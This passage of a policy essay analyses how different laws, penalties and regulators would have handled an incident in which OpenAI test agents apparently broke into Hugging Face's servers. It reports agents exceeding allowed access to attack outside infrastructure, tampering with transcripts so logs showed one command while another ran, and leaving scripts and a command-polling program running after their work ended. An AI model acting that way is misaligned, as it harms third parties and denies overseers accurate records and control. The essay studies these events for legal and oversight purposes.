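| Whistleblowers | Many possible witnesses | Usually none |
| Outside testing | Works, including on internal models if the law gives access | Works only if the person publishes the model |

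When a home user breaks the ban, the first real evidence will usually be in a victim's logs. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their logs, which helped the two companies match their cases. But someone working through hacked computers might leave only the names of other victims in the logs.

Laboratories can also use software to monitor their agents. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI knew about this incident when it improved its monitors, so the estimate may overstate how well they work.

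### Establishing what happened

The first official explanation was partly wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models that broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check their method.

Correcting this required reviewing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free. This was too much for the investigators to read, so they had AI agents do most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

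A court would also have to ask whether the logs were accurate. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, though the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a prosecutor relying on such a log would have to establish whether they do. A statute should require companies to keep a second log on a machine the agent can't reach.

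OpenAI set the dates the outside investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they stand by their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. American law didn't require OpenAI to publish so much detail, as Platformer points out, so the next company could publish less. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Legislators could require companies to give investigators that access after a serious incident.

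### What a prosecutor would have had to prove

If each kind of law had been in force that July, a ban on systems able to hack into computers would have been the easiest to apply, because a prosecutor could have proved the ability from the logs. The parties would have argued about what OpenAI knew. Employees saw disallowed internet access in May, but American courts disagree about how far a prosecutor may combine what different employees knew.

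Recklessness would be easier to show. The best evidence for it is the June 27 decision to let the hacking test continue after staff had traced the scanning to it. The defence would reply that staff knew about activity inside OpenAI's network, not about a danger to another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some should have led to an earlier response, but it made that judgment with hindsight, so the concession doesn't prove what anyone understood in June.

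A release ban would not have applied to most of the case, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so a prosecutor could have argued that the public version failed the law's safety condition. OpenAI would have responded by citing its own later measurements, in which the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

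Under a conduct rule, Hugging Face's logs would prove the intrusion. If the rule made operators liable for their agents' break-ins, this proof would nearly settle the case. But the main federal computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The agents' purpose is a poor substitute for human intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

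A charge of shutdown resistance would have been much weaker under any of these laws, because OpenAI's account describes no agent blocking an order to stop. Tom's Hardware reported that an OpenAI agent ignored a kill switch, but that may have been a different event. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know why and didn't examine how those runs ended.

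The working definition also covers programs that an agent started. Some agents left scripts that sent messages after the agents had handed in their work. Nobody had ordered those agents to stop, so the scripts probably don't count. Other agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. If it kept running after an OpenAI employee had ordered the agents to stop, it might count, but a prosecutor would need to prove both the order and the timing.

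None of this shows that the models couldn't resist shutdown. To prove a violation of a ban on that ability, the government would have to get the locked model from OpenAI and test it.

A control duty fits the facts better. OpenAI's first alert in the final investigation came on July 19. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, and on July 29 it shut down one more version that it had found. An inspector could ask why that took ten days. A company that didn't know everything it was running could have such a delay even if its agents didn't resist. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by model or type of task.

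### Why a company might avoid testing

If a statute bans knowingly having a capability, prosecutors would ask for the test report first, so a company can have a strong reason not to test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can resist shutdown, a test costs $1 million, and a positive result would force it to withdraw a product worth $200 million. Testing would cost it $61 million on average (30% of $200 million, plus the test). Skipping the test would cost nothing unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness.

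Removing the word "knowingly" doesn't solve this. If regulators had a 5% chance of discovering the ability in an untested model and fined the company $1 billion, the average cost of not testing would be 30% × 5% × $1 billion, or $15 million. The company would still save money by not testing.

A right to repair the model changes the result much more. If the company may report the ability and fix it for $10 million, testing costs $4 million on average (30% of $10 million, plus the test). A separate duty to test then needs only a modest penalty, because a regulator can easily notice a missing report. If the regulator has a 90% chance of noticing, a fine of about $4.5 million is enough. If the law required testing but still made the company withdraw the product, the fine would have to be about $68 million.

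### What each protection lets through

A statute could bar prosecutors from using a company's test results against it, so that companies aren't afraid to test. But a company might then run a quick test just to stop prosecutors from using a damaging fact. The protection should therefore cover only the company's report, so that a regulator can still establish the same fact with its own test. It should also end if the company keeps using the system without fixing it.

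Environmental law has a good precedent for giving companies time to correct violations. The Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for a company that discloses a violation within 21 days of finding it and generally corrects it within 60 days. But a system can do a lot of damage in 60 days, and the company may wrongly believe it has fixed the fault. In early July, OpenAI blocked the route its agents had used and resumed testing two days after it opened the investigation, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. A regulator should see that a dangerous system has passed a new test before it runs again.

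A duty to test won't reveal violations that the tests don't cover. Testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test with reduced safeguards. The statute should therefore include containment rules and require continuous monitoring of the most dangerous tests.

Liability for wilful blindness does not cover a company that never considered whether its model had the banned capability, or one that assumed it didn't. Such liability works best as a backstop to a duty to test, with civil penalties for failing to test and criminal penalties for falsifying a test.

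### How large a penalty has to be

A company that thinks only about money will break the law if its gain, *G*, is greater than the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the penalty, *F*. To deter it, the penalty must be greater than *G*/*p*. If a violation earns the company $50 million, the required penalty depends heavily on the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
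|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 90% | $56 million |

Making the company also hand over its gain hardly changes the figure in the first row. The company would lose the $50 million only if caught, so the additional penalty would still have to exceed $950 million. Penalties under Lieu's bill, ordinarily capped at $2 million a day, would take at least 500 days to reach $1 billion.

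A small firm can't pay a very large fine. If it has $3 million and a 5% chance of being caught, its average loss is at most $150,000, so a violation that gains it more than that is worthwhile however large the statutory fine. Legislators could require firms to carry insurance, and insurers would probably ask for test results before selling it. But some honest start-ups might be unable to buy a policy, and someone breaking the law at home wouldn't look for one. Better detection helps deter both rich and poor offenders, although it costs the government money.

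The formula leaves out losses other than legal penalties. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in and described significant costs and delays, though no court had ordered it to pay. The formula also assumes that executives calculate carefully, but people racing competitors may underestimate the chance of getting caught.

### Prison, dissolution and deletion

Prison can deter people who have no money to pay a fine, and executives whose company would pay it for them. It works badly when knowledge is spread across a company. The employees who saw the message board in May weren't the leaders who handled the July response, and jailing either group for the whole failure would be hard to justify. Engineers might also write less down if they feared prison. Prison makes more sense for acts that one person can clearly choose, such as destroying logs, lying to an inspector or disobeying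 an order to switch a system off.

Dissolving a company is difficult to undo if the court was wrong. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Governments may also hesitate to dissolve a laboratory that hospitals and agencies depend on, so executives may not believe the threat.

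The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used a narrower remedy, ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete models built with data its app had collected from children without proper consent. Both cases were settlements about improperly used data, and deletion took away what the companies had gained from it. They don't establish that the FTC can order a company to delete a model because of what the model can do, so a capability ban should grant that power expressly.

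A deletion order also has to identify everything the company must delete, including any copies, backups and fine-tuned versions, and should require a named executive to swear that none remain. Even a company trying to lock down a model can overlook a copy, as OpenAI did with the extra version it found on July 29. The model may also have produced training data for its successors, but deleting every model that learned from its output would be much more drastic, and often unnecessary if those models shut down reliably.

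### Copies and developers out of reach

A deletion order cannot remove every copy of a model's published weights. The model runs without a connection to its developer, so the developer cannot disable it remotely, and removing the file from a hosting site only prevents new downloads there. If 50,000 people have downloaded the file and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, 500 people still have copies, and any of them can upload it again. In 2023, after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, the company asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate.

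The authorities may be unable to punish a developer abroad even when they know who it is. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and few countries are likely to have a matching law against an AI capability. Some, including China, don't extradite their own citizens. The government can still act against a foreign company's local assets and customers. The EU's powers over general-purpose models, for example, apply to any company that offers one there, wherever its headquarters are (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Blocking sales puts pressure on a company that sells subscriptions but has very little effect on someone who gives weights away. The government can do little more in that case than pressure hosting sites and cloud providers within its own borders.

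A company that switches off a model to comply with an American order may also cut off foreign customers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on U.S. technology. Foreign governments worried about losing access may prefer open-weight models, which no American order can disable, so aggressive use of shutdown powers could encourage the use of the models that are hardest to control.

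### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator power to inspect advanced models. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. It can also seek access to source code and, in extreme cases, require a developer to withdraw a model (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €33 billion, the maximum fine is about €1 billion.

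Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% on fines for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the AI Act applies the 3% ceiling to those refusals too. The AI Act's rule is better because a company with something to hide would refuse an inspection if refusing cost less than failing it.

The first reported use of these powers was a set of written questions about security, safety and copyright. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* says the Commission didn't name the recipients and left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the laboratories with the most capable models had to answer. Private dialogue may well produce better information than a questionnaire,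 but it leaves less of a public record.

A shortage of staff may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. Citing the Commission's answer to a member of the European Parliament, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office employs more than 140 people, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. That is little more than one member of the safety unit for each company that received questions. In the Hugging Face investigation, three specialists took six days to study mainly one week of one incident, with a cooperative company and free computing. Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

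The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never put the research model that did most of the hacking on the market, so the Office might have had little authority over it, even if the Office's powers had begun a month earlier. The Office could have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell. An American law meant to catch such an incident would have to give inspectors access to internal models, including those under test, and pay for enough specialists to examine them.
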